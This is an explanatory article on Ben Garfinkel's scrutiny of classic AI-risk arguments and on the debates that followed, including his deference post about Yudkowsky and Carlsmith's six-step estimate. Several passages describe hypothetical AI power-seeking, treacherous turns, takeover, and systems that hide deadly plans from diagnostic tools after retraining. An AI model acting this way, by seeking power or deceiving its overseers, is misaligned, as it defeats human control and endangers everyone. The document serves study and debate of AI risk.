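# Ben Garfinkel's scrutiny of AI risk arguments: its influence and its critics

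## Who Ben Garfinkel is and what he argued about AI risk

Ben Garfinkel is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should handle artificial intelligence. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, and later became head of the Centre for the Governance of AI, an organisation that grew out of it. From 2018 he argued that people worried about AI had accepted, with too little scrutiny, the best-known arguments for existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. He was sympathetic to their concern and thought that AI safety and AI governance deserved high priority, but he considered the published arguments for this weaker than most people supposed.

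Most of Garfinkel's case comes from a talk and an interview. He gave the talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018), at EA Global London, a conference of effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. The later interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), is much longer. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within the movement, released it on 9 July 2020, nine months after the first recording. The delay was mainly because Garfinkel and the interviewer, Howie Lempel, redid parts they thought they had not got right. The first recording therefore predates GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. Soon after the release, Garfinkel answered readers' questions in an online thread, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, which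 contains some of his most careful formulations.

### The classic arguments

The "classic arguments" are the case for AI risk in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and in earlier essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI safety researcher. Garfinkel told his London audience that these writings tend to share one disaster story. A single AI system suddenly jumps far past every other system and every human in ability. Its makers then give it a goal that turns out to be far too simple, and the system pursues that goal in ways they never intended. In the standard illustration, the owner of a paperclip factory finds a superintelligent machine on the doorstep and gives it the goal "maximize paperclip production". The machine then takes over the world's resources to make paperclips.

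Garfinkel finds three claims underlying the story. Sudden emergence is the claim that AI will jump quickly from unremarkable to vastly superhuman ability, perhaps in one system. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a highly capable system could in principle have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to gain power and avoid being shut down, because both help it achieve them. Together, these claims describe a frightening scenario in which a system far stronger than its makers arrives before anyone has practised on a slightly weaker one, and probably has a motive to get people out of the way, whatever its goal happens to be.

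In 2018 he also criticised the literature as a whole. There was very little of it, and hardly any expert sceptics had answered it point by point. Most of it predated the rise of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that now dominates the field. It relied on abstract concepts such as "optimization power" and on thought experiments whose weight as evidence was hard to judge. Many AI researchers who encountered a shortened version of the arguments found it implausible. None of this makes the arguments wrong, so his objections to the three claims themselves matter more.

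### Sudden emergence

Writers who expect a sudden jump have usually argued that a program good enough at programming would improve its own code, become better at improving it, and repeat the process until humans lost control. Garfinkel found this hard to reconcile with how engineers practise machine learning. A trained system is mostly a very large collection of numbers, which a learning algorithm has adjusted using large amounts of data and computation. It contains no body of hand-written rules that a clever program could quickly rewrite. To become much more capable, it would ordinarily need more training, which takes hardware and time. This objection makes one route to a sudden jump less plausible but doesn't rule out others. In the talk, he called the whole question "wooly" and referred listeners to Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, two researchers who had argued that massive jumps were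 unlikely.

A person can expect AI to transform the economy within a few years and still doubt that it will emerge suddenly as a "brain in a box", the nickname for a lone system that leaps ahead of everything else. Garfinkel pointed out that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, in their long public debate on the subject, both assumed that growth would become much faster. They disagreed about how abrupt and extreme the acceleration would be, and about whether it would happen in one place.

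He regarded this as one of the biggest cruxes in the debate, because gradual progress changes what people can learn along the way. If progress is gradual, developers carry out many training runs over several years, produce many systems of middling ability, and use them in many different fields. No single run starts out looking harmless and ends with a takeover. If a training method tends to produce deceptive systems, Garfinkel expected someone to catch a clumsy or harmless deception before a dangerous one.

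Garfinkel did not think that rival AI systems would protect people by holding one another in check. He remarked that endangered gorillas should not count on warring human communities to balance each other out. He thought gradual progress would be safer because it would provide early warnings and allow for trial and error, and he accepted that more abrupt progress would carry more risk. Early warnings help only to the extent that people are ready to act on them.

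### Orthogonality, and where goals come from

Garfinkel accepts the orthogonality thesis, which rules out the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine would recognize what is right and do it. But the thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't establish how likely engineers are to build a highly intelligent machine with a very harmful goal.

Garfinkel thinks readers can slide from the orthogonality thesis to a stronger claim, which he calls the process orthogonality thesis, that giving a system abilities and giving it goals are separate processes. The paperclip machine illustrates this claim because people build its intelligence first and then type a goal into the slot. If AI development worked this way, abilities would keep advancing regardless of progress on goals, and safety researchers would face a deadline for working out what to put in the slot.

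Garfinkel's case against the process orthogonality thesis starts from a loose definition: an agent has the goal of doing X if it is sometimes useful to think of the agent as trying to do X. Agents come about through long series of changes. Programmers edit lines of code, learning algorithms update the rules by which systems pick their actions, and genes mutate during evolution. If the thesis were true, these changes would divide fairly cleanly into those that affect what the agent can do and those that affect what it is trying to do, but mostly they don't. The human genome, for example, doesn't divide neatly into ability genes and goal genes, and neither do the updates in a training run.

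Garfinkel used GPT-3 as an example. To whatever extent it had a goal, he wrote, the goal was to produce text that would not look surprising on the internet, and the same training process gave it both that goal and the skill to achieve it. If a developer wanted a descendant of GPT-3 to write better novels than people do, they would have to change its goal and its abilities together. Since nobody can write down a formula for the quality of a novel, the project would probably require progress on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, before it produced good novels.

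Garfinkel was describing how AI development usually goes, and he granted that a system's abilities can sometimes be separated from its goal. Adding a minus sign to the code of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could perhaps produce a machine that tries to lose. It would probably be worse at losing than Deep Blue was at winning, but still fairly good. Faster hardware also helps almost any kind of system, whatever its goal.

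A house-cleaning robot illustrates what this means for the risk of accidents. Suppose its developers reward it only for removing dust, even though people also want it not to harm the furniture or the cat. In the paperclip story, the owner discovers the mistake only once the machine is unstoppable. Garfinkel argues that the robot's developers would notice the bad goal during training, long before the simulated robot learned how to take over the world and probably before it learned to use a door knob. They would then have to find a better way of telling the robot what they want, or give up on selling robots.

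An accidental catastrophe would thus require two failures. Training methods that looked promising would have to produce murderous systems, and developers would have to miss every serious sign of trouble until they had built one. Garfinkel doubted both. He thought a method based on learning human preferences would have to be really terrible to end in mass killing, although he allowed that mesa-optimisation might be a counterargument. Mesa-optimisation is when training produces a system with goals of its own, which may differ from the goal it was trained on. He said he doubted that developers would miss the signs because he expected progress to be gradual. Much of the reassurance in the robot example therefore depends on that expectation.

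In the same exchange, he distinguished how hard alignment is from how likely an accident is. If nobody works out how to make a trustworthy automated city planner, cities may go without one. The danger is that people might unwittingly build such systems before they know how to make them safe.

In the talk, Garfinkel had also questioned the claim, stressed in the classic thought experiments, that a machine is bound to get human preferences wrong because they are too intricate for anyone to state precisely. Engineers already trained systems to do things that nobody can state precisely, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter, and he saw no reason why preferences should be different. This is a fair reply to the worry that a machine could not understand what people want, but a weaker one to the worry that it might understand and still pursue something else.

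### Instrumental convergence and the toy train

Philosophers still treat instrumental convergence as a central step in the case for risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies two claims that often underlie fear of advanced AI. The first is that artificial agents will tend by default to want things people do not want them to want, and the second is that it is difficult to make sure those tendencies are gone before releasing an agent. Instrumental convergence supports the first claim. Garfinkel's objection depends on what "default" means. It could mean the behaviour that most possible goals would favour, or the behaviour that engineers will get unless they take unusual care. A fact about the space of possible goals does not settle what engineers will get.

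He did not object to applying the thesis to machine learning, and noted that a recent paper had stated it formally for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. But he thought that, without further premises, it "at most weakly suggests existential doom". In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, he illustrated this with aeroplane windows. If each window can be open or shut, nearly every possible arrangement leaves at least one open, which is dangerous in flight. Passengers do not worry about this because nobody chooses the arrangement at random.

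A more exact version uses a toy train. Developers are training a program to drive the train, and they want it to stop just before a fork in the track. The train can end up at the stopping point, at the end of the left branch or at the end of the right branch. If a goal is a preference for one of these places over the others, and each goal is equally likely, then two goals out of three require the train to drive past the stopping point. Most of these goals therefore favour not stopping, much as most goals are supposed to favour gaining power.

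Each fork added to the track beyond the first turns one end of the line into two. A line with *k* forks therefore has *k* + 1 ends, and the share of goals that favour driving on is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). That share is two thirds with one fork and 1,000,001 out of 1,000,002 with a million, so a train that stops would be extremely rare, going by the count of goals.

The training, however, is just as hard as before. The developers reward the program when the train stops before the first fork and withhold the reward when it doesn't. The program has to learn where to brake, and the track beyond the fork doesn't affect how hard that is. A learning algorithm follows the feedback it gets, which here favours stopping, rather than choosing at random from all possible goals. A behaviour can therefore be more convergent without being harder to train away.

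The example makes the developers' task easier in several ways. They know precisely which behaviour they want and can see at a glance whether they have got it. An overrun does no harm, since somebody can pick the train up and put it back. The example also assumes that a program that stops in training will keep stopping afterwards, which rules out the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while people can stop it and harmfully once they cannot. And nothing else that the developers want lies beyond the fork. By contrast, extra resources would help an agent whose job is to make money, and the feedback itself might reward acquiring them. The example therefore refutes the inference that training will probably produce a behaviour because most goals favour it, but leaves open whether training real agents out of seeking power is easy or hard.

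### High stakes and leverage

In the talk, Garfinkel also questioned a common reason for working on AI, separate from the risk of accidents. He thought many people came to the field by reasoning that the long-run future matters most, that technology will change it enormously, that AI will probably change it more than other technologies, and that working on AI is therefore a good way to shape it. He largely accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion follows. He argued that people also need leverage, which means finding something that could go either way and will then foreseeably stay good or bad for a very long time. Electricity, steel and the wheel all changed the world, but it is hard to think what anyone present at the beginning could have done to make them turn out lastingly better. He asked his listeners to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wants industry to go well for people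 today, and it is not clear that such a person could have done much.

In the later thread Garfinkel explained why the start of farming was probably similar. Many separate communities had rival interests and little ability to make binding promises to each other. If farming gave one community an edge, its neighbours had to take it up or lose out, so farming spread even though some evidence suggests people often preferred to hunt and gather. Customs also drifted over the centuries, especially before writing, so any deliberate influence was unlikely to last.

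Two revolutions are little evidence for a general rule, and Garfinkel could see how AI might be an exception. Very abrupt and centralised progress could leave one political community far stronger than all the others. Values and institutions might also be more stable if machines largely run the world. He agreed with a questioner that the comparison with past revolutions is only as good as the assumption of a slow AI takeoff, so this argument, too, depends on his doubts about sudden emergence.

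In London he considered three places where leverage might still exist. The first was that AI could destabilise relations between great powers. He called this danger important and badly under-researched, though he thought even a mid-sized war might have little effect on the very long run. The second was that decisions about AI could become permanent, but apart from the major religions he knew of few human choices that had lasted for thousands of years, and fewer whose results anyone could have foreseen. The third was accidents, about which he had the doubts already described. He admitted that he had once worried mostly about accidents and now worried more about instability. This was possibly a case of "justification drift", his term for when a community stays interested in a cause while its reasons change, which he regarded as a warning sign.

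### What he did not claim

Garfinkel's scepticism is easy to overstate. After a few weeks of questions, he stressed that he does not think orthogonality or instrumental convergence is incorrect as traditionally formulated. But in his view they fall far short of establishing a high level of risk, and many presentations had treated them as nearly enough. He treated sudden emergence differently, as a premise that might simply be false. He did not claim to be the first to see the problems, and he credited Hanson and Grace with good critiques from more than a decade before.

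Garfinkel rejected the idea that advanced AI is too distant to worry about. He said in 2018 that nobody could be confident about the timing, and that he would not put the chance of "interesting things" within thirty years much below one per cent. He reminded the audience that he was not a technical researcher, that he was judging only published arguments, and that many safety researchers had reasons they had never written down.

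Garfinkel shared some of the old worry. He felt that if people build systems more powerful than themselves, with goals that differ from theirs in some subtle but important way, they will be unable to stop those systems from doing things they do not want, and that it may be hard to be sure the goals do not differ in this way. He did not know whether anyone could turn this intuition into a rigorous argument, but he expected to keep feeling its pull even if the newer arguments for AI risk also proved to have serious faults.

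Garfinkel recommended more work on AI risk. He told the London audience that there was no decisive argument for any particular way of improving the far future. He could put a rough minimum on the danger from nuclear war, because it had nearly happened and he would not put the chance of humanity recovering from it above 99 per cent, but he could not do the same for AI. He still thought AI was possibly the most promising area to work on, largely because, by his count, fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on its safety or governance with the very long term in view. Two years later, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next century at one per cent or less, and said even that was more than high enough to justify "a lot of work and concern".

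## His influence on how effective altruists and AI safety researchers argue

By July 2020 Garfinkel believed that effective altruists had become less alarmed about AI, and that something had gone wrong in their earlier reasoning. In the question thread after the interview, he recalled that a few years earlier longtermists, the effective altruists who give most weight to the far future, had felt that AI was by far the most urgent problem, that the risk was very high, and that AI as capable as people would probably arrive soon and suddenly. It was an open question whether to encourage anyone to start a doctorate in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they graduated. Since then he had seen belief in very short timelines and sudden jumps decline, and worries about AI become more varied. He warned that his memory might be exaggerated and asked whether others shared it.

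New evidence could explain such a change, but he doubted that it was the whole explanation. The arguments for gradual progress, which had done much to change minds, did not depend on any recent discovery, and some had been in print for more than ten years. Machine learning had largely displaced older, hand-programmed AI by the time *Superintelligence* came out. Little new evidence for long timelines had appeared, except that nobody had built advanced AI yet. So either the earlier alarm or the later calm was mistaken.

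He was unsure what the mistake was, but he thought people should have worked harder in the first few years after the book to criticise the classic arguments and restate them for machine learning. He also blamed epistemic deference, which means adopting a belief because trusted people hold it, without assessing the reasons. People often misjudged what prominent members of the community believed, and underestimated their uncertainty and optimism. He thought money and careers might still have gone to roughly the right places. So few people worked on AI safety and governance in 2017 that he was not confident the movement had put too much into them.

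### Did people change their minds?

One commenter, who had joined these discussions in mid-2016, remembered the period differently. The commenter recalled that the main positions already existed in 2016, with the outlook of MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, on one side and Christiano's work on aligning systems built with ordinary machine learning on the other. In summer 2017, staff at important organisations were already saying that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture. Most people with a considered view in 2017 still held it in 2020, and one influential researcher with very short timelines had shortened them further. The commenter thought the community looked different mainly because younger people had joined, who tended to have a machine learning background and to agree with Christiano.

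Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom the commenter had listed among these newcomers, replied that his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He said that none of the people on the list, himself included, had started out in machine learning, and he suspected that they had all moved into it because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. The commenter accepted the correction. Shah's account weakens the idea that the newcomers got their views from their training, but newcomers could still account for much of the shift.

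The commenter mostly agreed with Garfinkel about deference and gave examples. In 2016 people would spend a long time interpreting a brief, cryptic remark that had reached them third-hand from a supposed authority. For a while people were excited that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", though nobody seemed to know which people, or how short the timelines were. The commenter thought an online course in machine learning would usually have been a better use of the time.

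These are the memories of a few insiders, and they conflict. Firmer evidence came two years later, when *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) cited a survey of people at a dozen organisations concerned with AI risk. Most of the researchers gave the classic catastrophe scenario less weight than they had when they entered the field. If they remembered their earlier views correctly, individuals had changed their minds, so the arrival of newcomers can't fully explain the shift. Gwern Branwen, a writer who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, suggested in the comments that the researchers might have come to take other disasters more seriously, which would lower the classic scenario's share without making them any less worried.

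It is unclear how much of the change was due to Garfinkel, because others had criticized the classic arguments before him. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, objected to a slide of Garfinkel's that seemed to imply nobody had noticed the flaws until recently. Dai had written about several of them, and he was pessimistic about AI for reasons the classic arguments mostly did not capture. Garfinkel replied that he had not meant to imply this, and pointed to the critiques by Hanson and Grace. He thought Christiano's 2018 post against a fast takeoff had been "pretty influential" in changing views, and saw no clear reason why someone could not have written it in the mid-2000s.

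The dates also limit his share of the credit. If staff at the main organisations were already discussing a replacement for the classic picture in summer 2017, that was before his London talk. By his own account, safety researchers mostly agreed when he raised the problems with them, and he thought the classic arguments by then had more influence outside the core of the field than inside it. He was mainly trying to reach organisations choosing between causes and young people choosing careers.

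### Traces of his own influence

One response that can be tied directly to Garfinkel came from a LessWrong reader who liked his 2018 talk. The reader concluded from it that the field had no good critics, because nobody both qualified and seriously invested was trying to refute the arguments, and well-known sceptics in machine learning thought them too obviously wrong to be worth much of their time. He gave no sign of being less worried, but he wanted people to strengthen the case for AI risk and proposed a flow chart of its possible routes. He also accepted Garfinkel's point about justification drift, writing that the case for MIRI's outlook had come to rely more on mesa-optimisation and on the odd errors that image classifiers and similar systems make. He considered these good arguments but far from conclusive.

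One listener wrote that, after hearing the 2020 interview, he lowered his estimate of the chance of a takeoff lasting less than six months, at some point this century, from 10–30 per cent to 5–20 per cent. His estimate had probably been 50 per cent just after he read *Superintelligence*, so most of the drop came before he heard the interview. He said he was not an expert and expected his views to change again.

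A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, which reported new work to AI safety researchers, summarised the interview and named mesa-optimisation as the best current case for AI risk. When a reader asked where anyone had set out that case in full, the contributor replied that they wished someone had, and gave an analogy as the clearest version available. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans now pursue other goals, so an AI system selected in training for one goal might also end up pursuing another. Garfinkel had been asking for a full account of this kind, and in 2020 the people who found the newer argument most convincing agreed that no one had yet written one.

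Another commenter asked what difference such debates make. Garfinkel hoped that an essay that tripled everybody's credence in sudden emergence would affect how much attention effective altruists gave to AI and which dangers they studied. The commenter guessed that it would change what people did by no more than about 10 per cent, because people also consider talent, how neglected a problem is and the chance of making progress when they choose what to work on, and because much safety work is useful whether AI progress is sudden or gradual. Neither had data, but if the commenter was right, Garfinkel could have been correct about the arguments and still have changed few decisions.

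Garfinkel said people also sometimes pointed to the talk when outsiders worried that effective altruists accepted AI risk too uncritically. He thought this kind of work might reduce the impression of groupthink. But people can praise a critic without changing how they think, so these citations are better evidence about the movement's reputation than about its reasoning.

### The 2022 post on deference

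By 2022 alarm had returned, and Yudkowsky had published an essay, widely known as "Death with Dignity", in which he treated it as almost certain that misaligned AI would kill everyone. Garfinkel published his post on deference on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 June that year. He thought many people were more frightened than they needed to be, partly because they trusted Yudkowsky's judgement, and he feared that exaggerated estimates would lead to bad funding decisions, anxiety and a reputation for cultishness. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk at length.

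His evidence was six examples, which he acknowledged were cherry-picked. He considered two of them fairly clear failures. Until at least 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

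Garfinkel called the next three disputable. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had imagined a few programmers in a basement finding a deep insight and writing a program that needed little computing power and soon took over the world. Later progress had depended on enormous amounts of data and computation. Yudkowsky had also treated the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive, putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent, though Garfinkel thought they still had large gaps.

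The fifth example was about coherence arguments, which start from a theorem that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising a numerical score for outcomes. Yudkowsky used them to argue that advanced AI would pursue goals in a dangerous way. Shah and others had replied that the theorem implies very little about how a real system will behave, because almost any behaviour maximises some score. Garfinkel's last complaint was that, so far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

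Garfinkel noted that Yudkowsky was not asking anyone to defer to him and had not had time to check the post before it appeared. The comments ran to many thousands of words, and much of the criticism came from people who agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, since people who never make bold claims have no failures to list. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done better at this than almost anyone. Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker's probabilities do not necessarily deserve unusual weight. He argued that the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the danger was nearer 5 per cent or 99.

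Shah, who agreed with Garfinkel on this point, showed why the number matters. If the chance that AI kills everyone is *p*, preventing extinction from a pandemic matters only in the remaining 1 − *p* of cases, so the value of that work falls by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). The factor is 2 if *p* is 50 per cent and 10,000 if *p* is 99.99 per cent, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky. Another commenter guessed that the true figure was nearer 95 per cent, which gives a factor of 20.

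Ngo thought it a mistake to defer to someone's estimates one question at a time. He preferred to correct several coherent outlooks for overconfidence, divide money and effort among them, and follow each on the questions that matter most under it. Pandemic work would then keep its funding even if Yudkowsky's outlook received a share. Shah found this reasonable, but somebody still has to set the shares, and cutting one from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of all the resources. Ngo's scheme therefore still requires an answer to Garfinkel's question of how much weight Yudkowsky deserves. Ngo went on to write a fuller theory of deference, one of the clearest examples of the influence of Garfinkel's post.

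Branwen argued that the field's existence should count in Yudkowsky's favour, because almost nobody took the danger seriously when he began and whole organisations now did. Garfinkel replied with the example of an imaginary forecaster who says in 2020 that there is a 50 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invades Ukraine, everyone else raises their estimates, though these stay closer to zero than to 50 per cent. The shift towards the forecaster's estimate doesn't show that it was ever sensible.

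Others attacked the examples. One commenter compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad high-school essay and pointed out that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned everything he wrote before 2002. The same commenter thought Yudkowsky was still right about sudden progress, and said Christiano had judged Hanson's predictions particularly bad. Christiano replied that he had meant Hanson's predictions about timing. He thought the world looked more like what Hanson had expected, with gradual progress spread across many groups. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, agreed that effective altruists deferred too much and that people should discuss track records in public, but objected that Garfinkel had listed disputed claims as though they were plain errors.

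In reflections added beneath *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel conceded that its central thesis was "importantly under-supported", because he had listed Yudkowsky's failures without weighing them against his long experience and early insight. He said he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that he might now drop the one about coherence. He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He was not persuaded by the comparison with a school essay, since few twenty-year-olds decide that a technology will kill everyone within a decade and start an organisation to prevent it.

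His concession is fair. A list made up only of someone's failures can't show how that person compares with anyone else. It can show that the person is fallible, which matters to readers who had assumed otherwise. At least one newcomer was such a reader, who had not known about the earlier failures and had wondered why so few people challenged the confident predictions of doom.

The dispute also complicates Garfinkel's account of a community growing calmer, since whatever calm he had noticed in 2020 did not last long. Ngo wrote that effective altruists had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Garfinkel himself wrote the post because he thought too many of them were frightened.

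### The case stated premise by premise

Meanwhile, other writers were setting out the argument in a form that is easier to check. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, published the best-known version in 2021 as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

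| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works in the world | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
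| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The six steps do not include sudden emergence, so the systems could arrive gradually and in large numbers, and many of them together could cause the damage. The third step is about what developers would find hard to build, which is close to the question Garfinkel had asked about instrumental convergence. The format also lets sceptics show exactly where they disagree. Someone who accepts every other figure but gives the third step 10 per cent gets an overall estimate of about 1.3 per cent.

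Garfinkel later reviewed Carlsmith's report, but that doesn't show that his criticism prompted it. Carlsmith worked at an organisation that was deciding how much to spend on AI risk, which was reason enough to write it. It is safer to treat the report as a parallel development.

The same goes for academic work on single steps of the argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the 2025 paper on instrumental convergence, uses decision theory to test the claim that power helps with most goals, and finds some truth in it. But one often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing what the agent wants, so the claim may predict little about a particular system. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-total power. Garfinkel had also accepted the claim while doubting how much it could establish, but he reached that view by thinking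 about how engineers train systems, while the paper makes its own formal argument.

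## Objections from researchers who think the risk is higher, and his replies

Many of the objections to Garfinkel's case came from people who questioned him online after the 2020 interview, and he answered several of them directly. Few of these critics defended the classic arguments in full. Most thought he had misdescribed the arguments, or that a repaired version would still point to serious danger.

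### Whether he described the arguments correctly

A presenter at the AISafety.com Reading Group recorded 80 minutes of video in reply to the interview. The presenter mainly objected that several arguments Garfinkel attacked appear neither in *Superintelligence* nor in the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. The presenter also thought an interview was a poor place to criticise a text, because people speak loosely and seldom say which passage they mean.

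Garfinkel, for example, attributed a "deadline picture" to "some of the classic presentations of risk" without naming a passage. In this picture, extremely intelligent systems will arrive on some future day, and disaster may follow unless people have learned by then how to give them the right goals. A listener can't tell whether Bostrom argued this or Garfinkel inferred it from stories like the paperclip machine.

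The presenter also objected to Garfinkel's answer about self-improvement. Lempel had asked him to assume that specialised AI systems were very good at programming AI, and Garfinkel replied more broadly, about AI doing science. Lempel later agreed that pressing him would have been useful. Lempel also pointed the presenter to Garfinkel's written versions, which include a detailed draft on sudden jumps. The presenter had dismissed the written versions early on and conceded that this might have been a mistake. But one of them is only a set of slides, and Lempel accepted that it might attract the same complaint.

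The complaint counts somewhat against Garfinkel's reading of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but less against his claims about AI. If Bostrom never assumed that developers would add goals separately, attacking that assumption doesn't refute him, but it still helps anyone who picked it up from a shortened version of his argument.

### Overextended or wrong

Sammy Martin, who commented in the question thread, thought the classic arguments were correct in the abstract but that people had applied them too literally. For example, people had turned a good reason to expect that progress will eventually be very fast into a forecast that one particular system would leap ahead. Martin held that any argument for AI risk still needs orthogonality, instrumental convergence and fast progress at some stage, along with premises about how engineers will build the systems and what goals the systems will have. Martin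 compared the early writings to the first rough picture in a new science, which later researchers fill in.

Garfinkel had similarly told Lempel and colleagues that a person who finds a gap in a mathematical proof may still trust the intuition behind it and hope to fill the gap. When Martin asked whether the old arguments had a correct "intuitive core", Garfinkel offered two versions. One is his lasting worry about powerful systems whose goals differ subtly from people's. The other is that AI systems already have safety problems, and future systems will have far more power and responsibility. Their failures could therefore do far more harm, and the worst failures may be very hard to rule out.

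Neither version requires a sudden jump. Garfinkel thought the worry about subtly different goals also lay behind Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, which does not depend on a sudden jump. He still wanted a good explanation of why such differences would be hard to prevent.

Garfinkel and Martin eventually agreed that orthogonality and instrumental convergence are true but insufficient, though they disagreed about speed. Garfinkel said it was an open question in economics whether growth will ever become much faster. He also thought the premise of sudden emergence might be false rather than incomplete.

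The distinction affects how far people should trust newer arguments. Garfinkel warned in one of his slides that a community which had overlooked faults in the old arguments should worry about its ability to judge new ones. That warning is weaker if the early writers got the basics right and left out the details. But showing that a premise is necessary does little to show that the conclusion is likely, just as finding oxygen in a house does little to show that the house will burn down, though a fire needs oxygen.

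### If goals and abilities develop together

Garfinkel took some comfort from his view that a system's goals and abilities usually develop during the same training process. Wei Dai was not persuaded of this, but argued that if it is true, the situation may be worse. In the deadline picture, disaster happens only if nobody works out which goals to give the system. If one process produces both goals and abilities, people might know which goals they want and still be unable to build a capable system that has them. They would then have to refrain from building a system they knew how to build, and Dai thought it might be difficult for all of humanity to coordinate on that.

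Garfinkel accepted the logic and admitted that the interview had covered the issue only briefly. He wasn't too worried, partly because he expected developers to move beyond what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "standard model", in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. Many useful products seem impossible to build that way, so companies have strong reasons to develop alternatives. One is reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people would approve of and uses those predictions as the reward. He found it hard to imagine that, if progress is gradual enough, anyone could build a world-destroying paperclip machine before people could use such methods fairly well.

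He thought that if the alternatives weren't ready in time, no sane person would have a reason to release a very powerful system with a hand-written objective. The danger would be obvious beforehand or become obvious in training, and people don't normally destroy themselves knowingly. He considered two exceptions.

In one scenario, states build such systems as doomsday machines to deter their enemies. Garfinkel thought this unlikely because a state would be less likely to survive using one than using nuclear weapons. It would also be hard to convince an enemy that an untested machine could do so much damage. States would probably be slow to change their strategy, which would give researchers more time, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests that the chance of use in any given year is low.

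In the other scenario, the technology spreads until it reaches a group that wants to destroy humanity. He expected that building such a machine would at first take a lot of computing power and many skilled engineers. Very few people want to destroy the world, and states would have unusually strong reasons to keep the technology away from them.

Garfinkel's reply assumes that developers who see the danger will stop. Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, had a much lower opinion of developers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). In one of his scenarios, a team finds its system planning to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans no longer show up, but the retraining has only hidden the behaviour from crude diagnostic tools. In another, a team knows its system is unsafe but releases it anyway because a state already has a copy of the code and is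 using it more recklessly.

Carlsmith, whose replies appear alongside the comments, expected a much bigger reaction to literal plans for killing everyone. He was less sure about subtler signs, and he found the case of the reckless state "pretty imaginable". That case is a problem for Garfinkel's answer. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if a rival acts first and 10 per cent if the company does. It has a reason to go ahead even though it wants to survive. People may refuse certain destruction and still accept this kind of gamble, so Dai's coordination problem remains.

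### Gradual progress and hidden faults

A reader named Elliot doubted that gradual progress would make people much safer. Elliot argued that progress could be fairly smooth and still leave one group a few months ahead of the next. In a world full of powerful specialised systems, the first AI more generally intelligent than a person could replace the people directing those systems and do the job much better. A system could also look perfectly aligned throughout training and reveal its fault only after becoming the most powerful agent on Earth, a situation developers can't reproduce in training.

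Garfinkel replied that smooth progress would blur the line between specialised and general systems. He expected people to automate the management of other AI systems bit by bit, and could imagine a program that was good at dividing computing power between training runs but little else. The smoother the progress, the harder he found it to see how one group could get far ahead, though he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be to make that plausible. On hidden faults, he argued that gradual progress would involve a great many training runs, giving developers many chances to catch a bad method. He did not directly address the point about a situation that training can't reproduce.

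Running systems many times helps only if the early runs can reveal the fault. Weak systems might deceive people clumsily and get caught, as Garfinkel expected. But if the harmful behaviour appears only in systems that can tell whether people are still able to stop them, a thousand earlier runs could all look fine. Ofer, another commenter in the thread, thought everything depended on whether a system would do something alarming before it was intelligent enough to realise that it should not cause alarm, and he doubted that anyone could be very confident either way. This was a fair summary of what was known in 2020, and it leaves Garfinkel's expectation reasonable but unproved.

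Soares doubted that people would get many warnings, or would use them well. He thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, because small improvements in the quality of thinking can greatly increase what it achieves. As an example, he said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds. He also called the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks and predicted that governments would still not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He expected AI companies to have far more money behind them than the few academics who defend that research.

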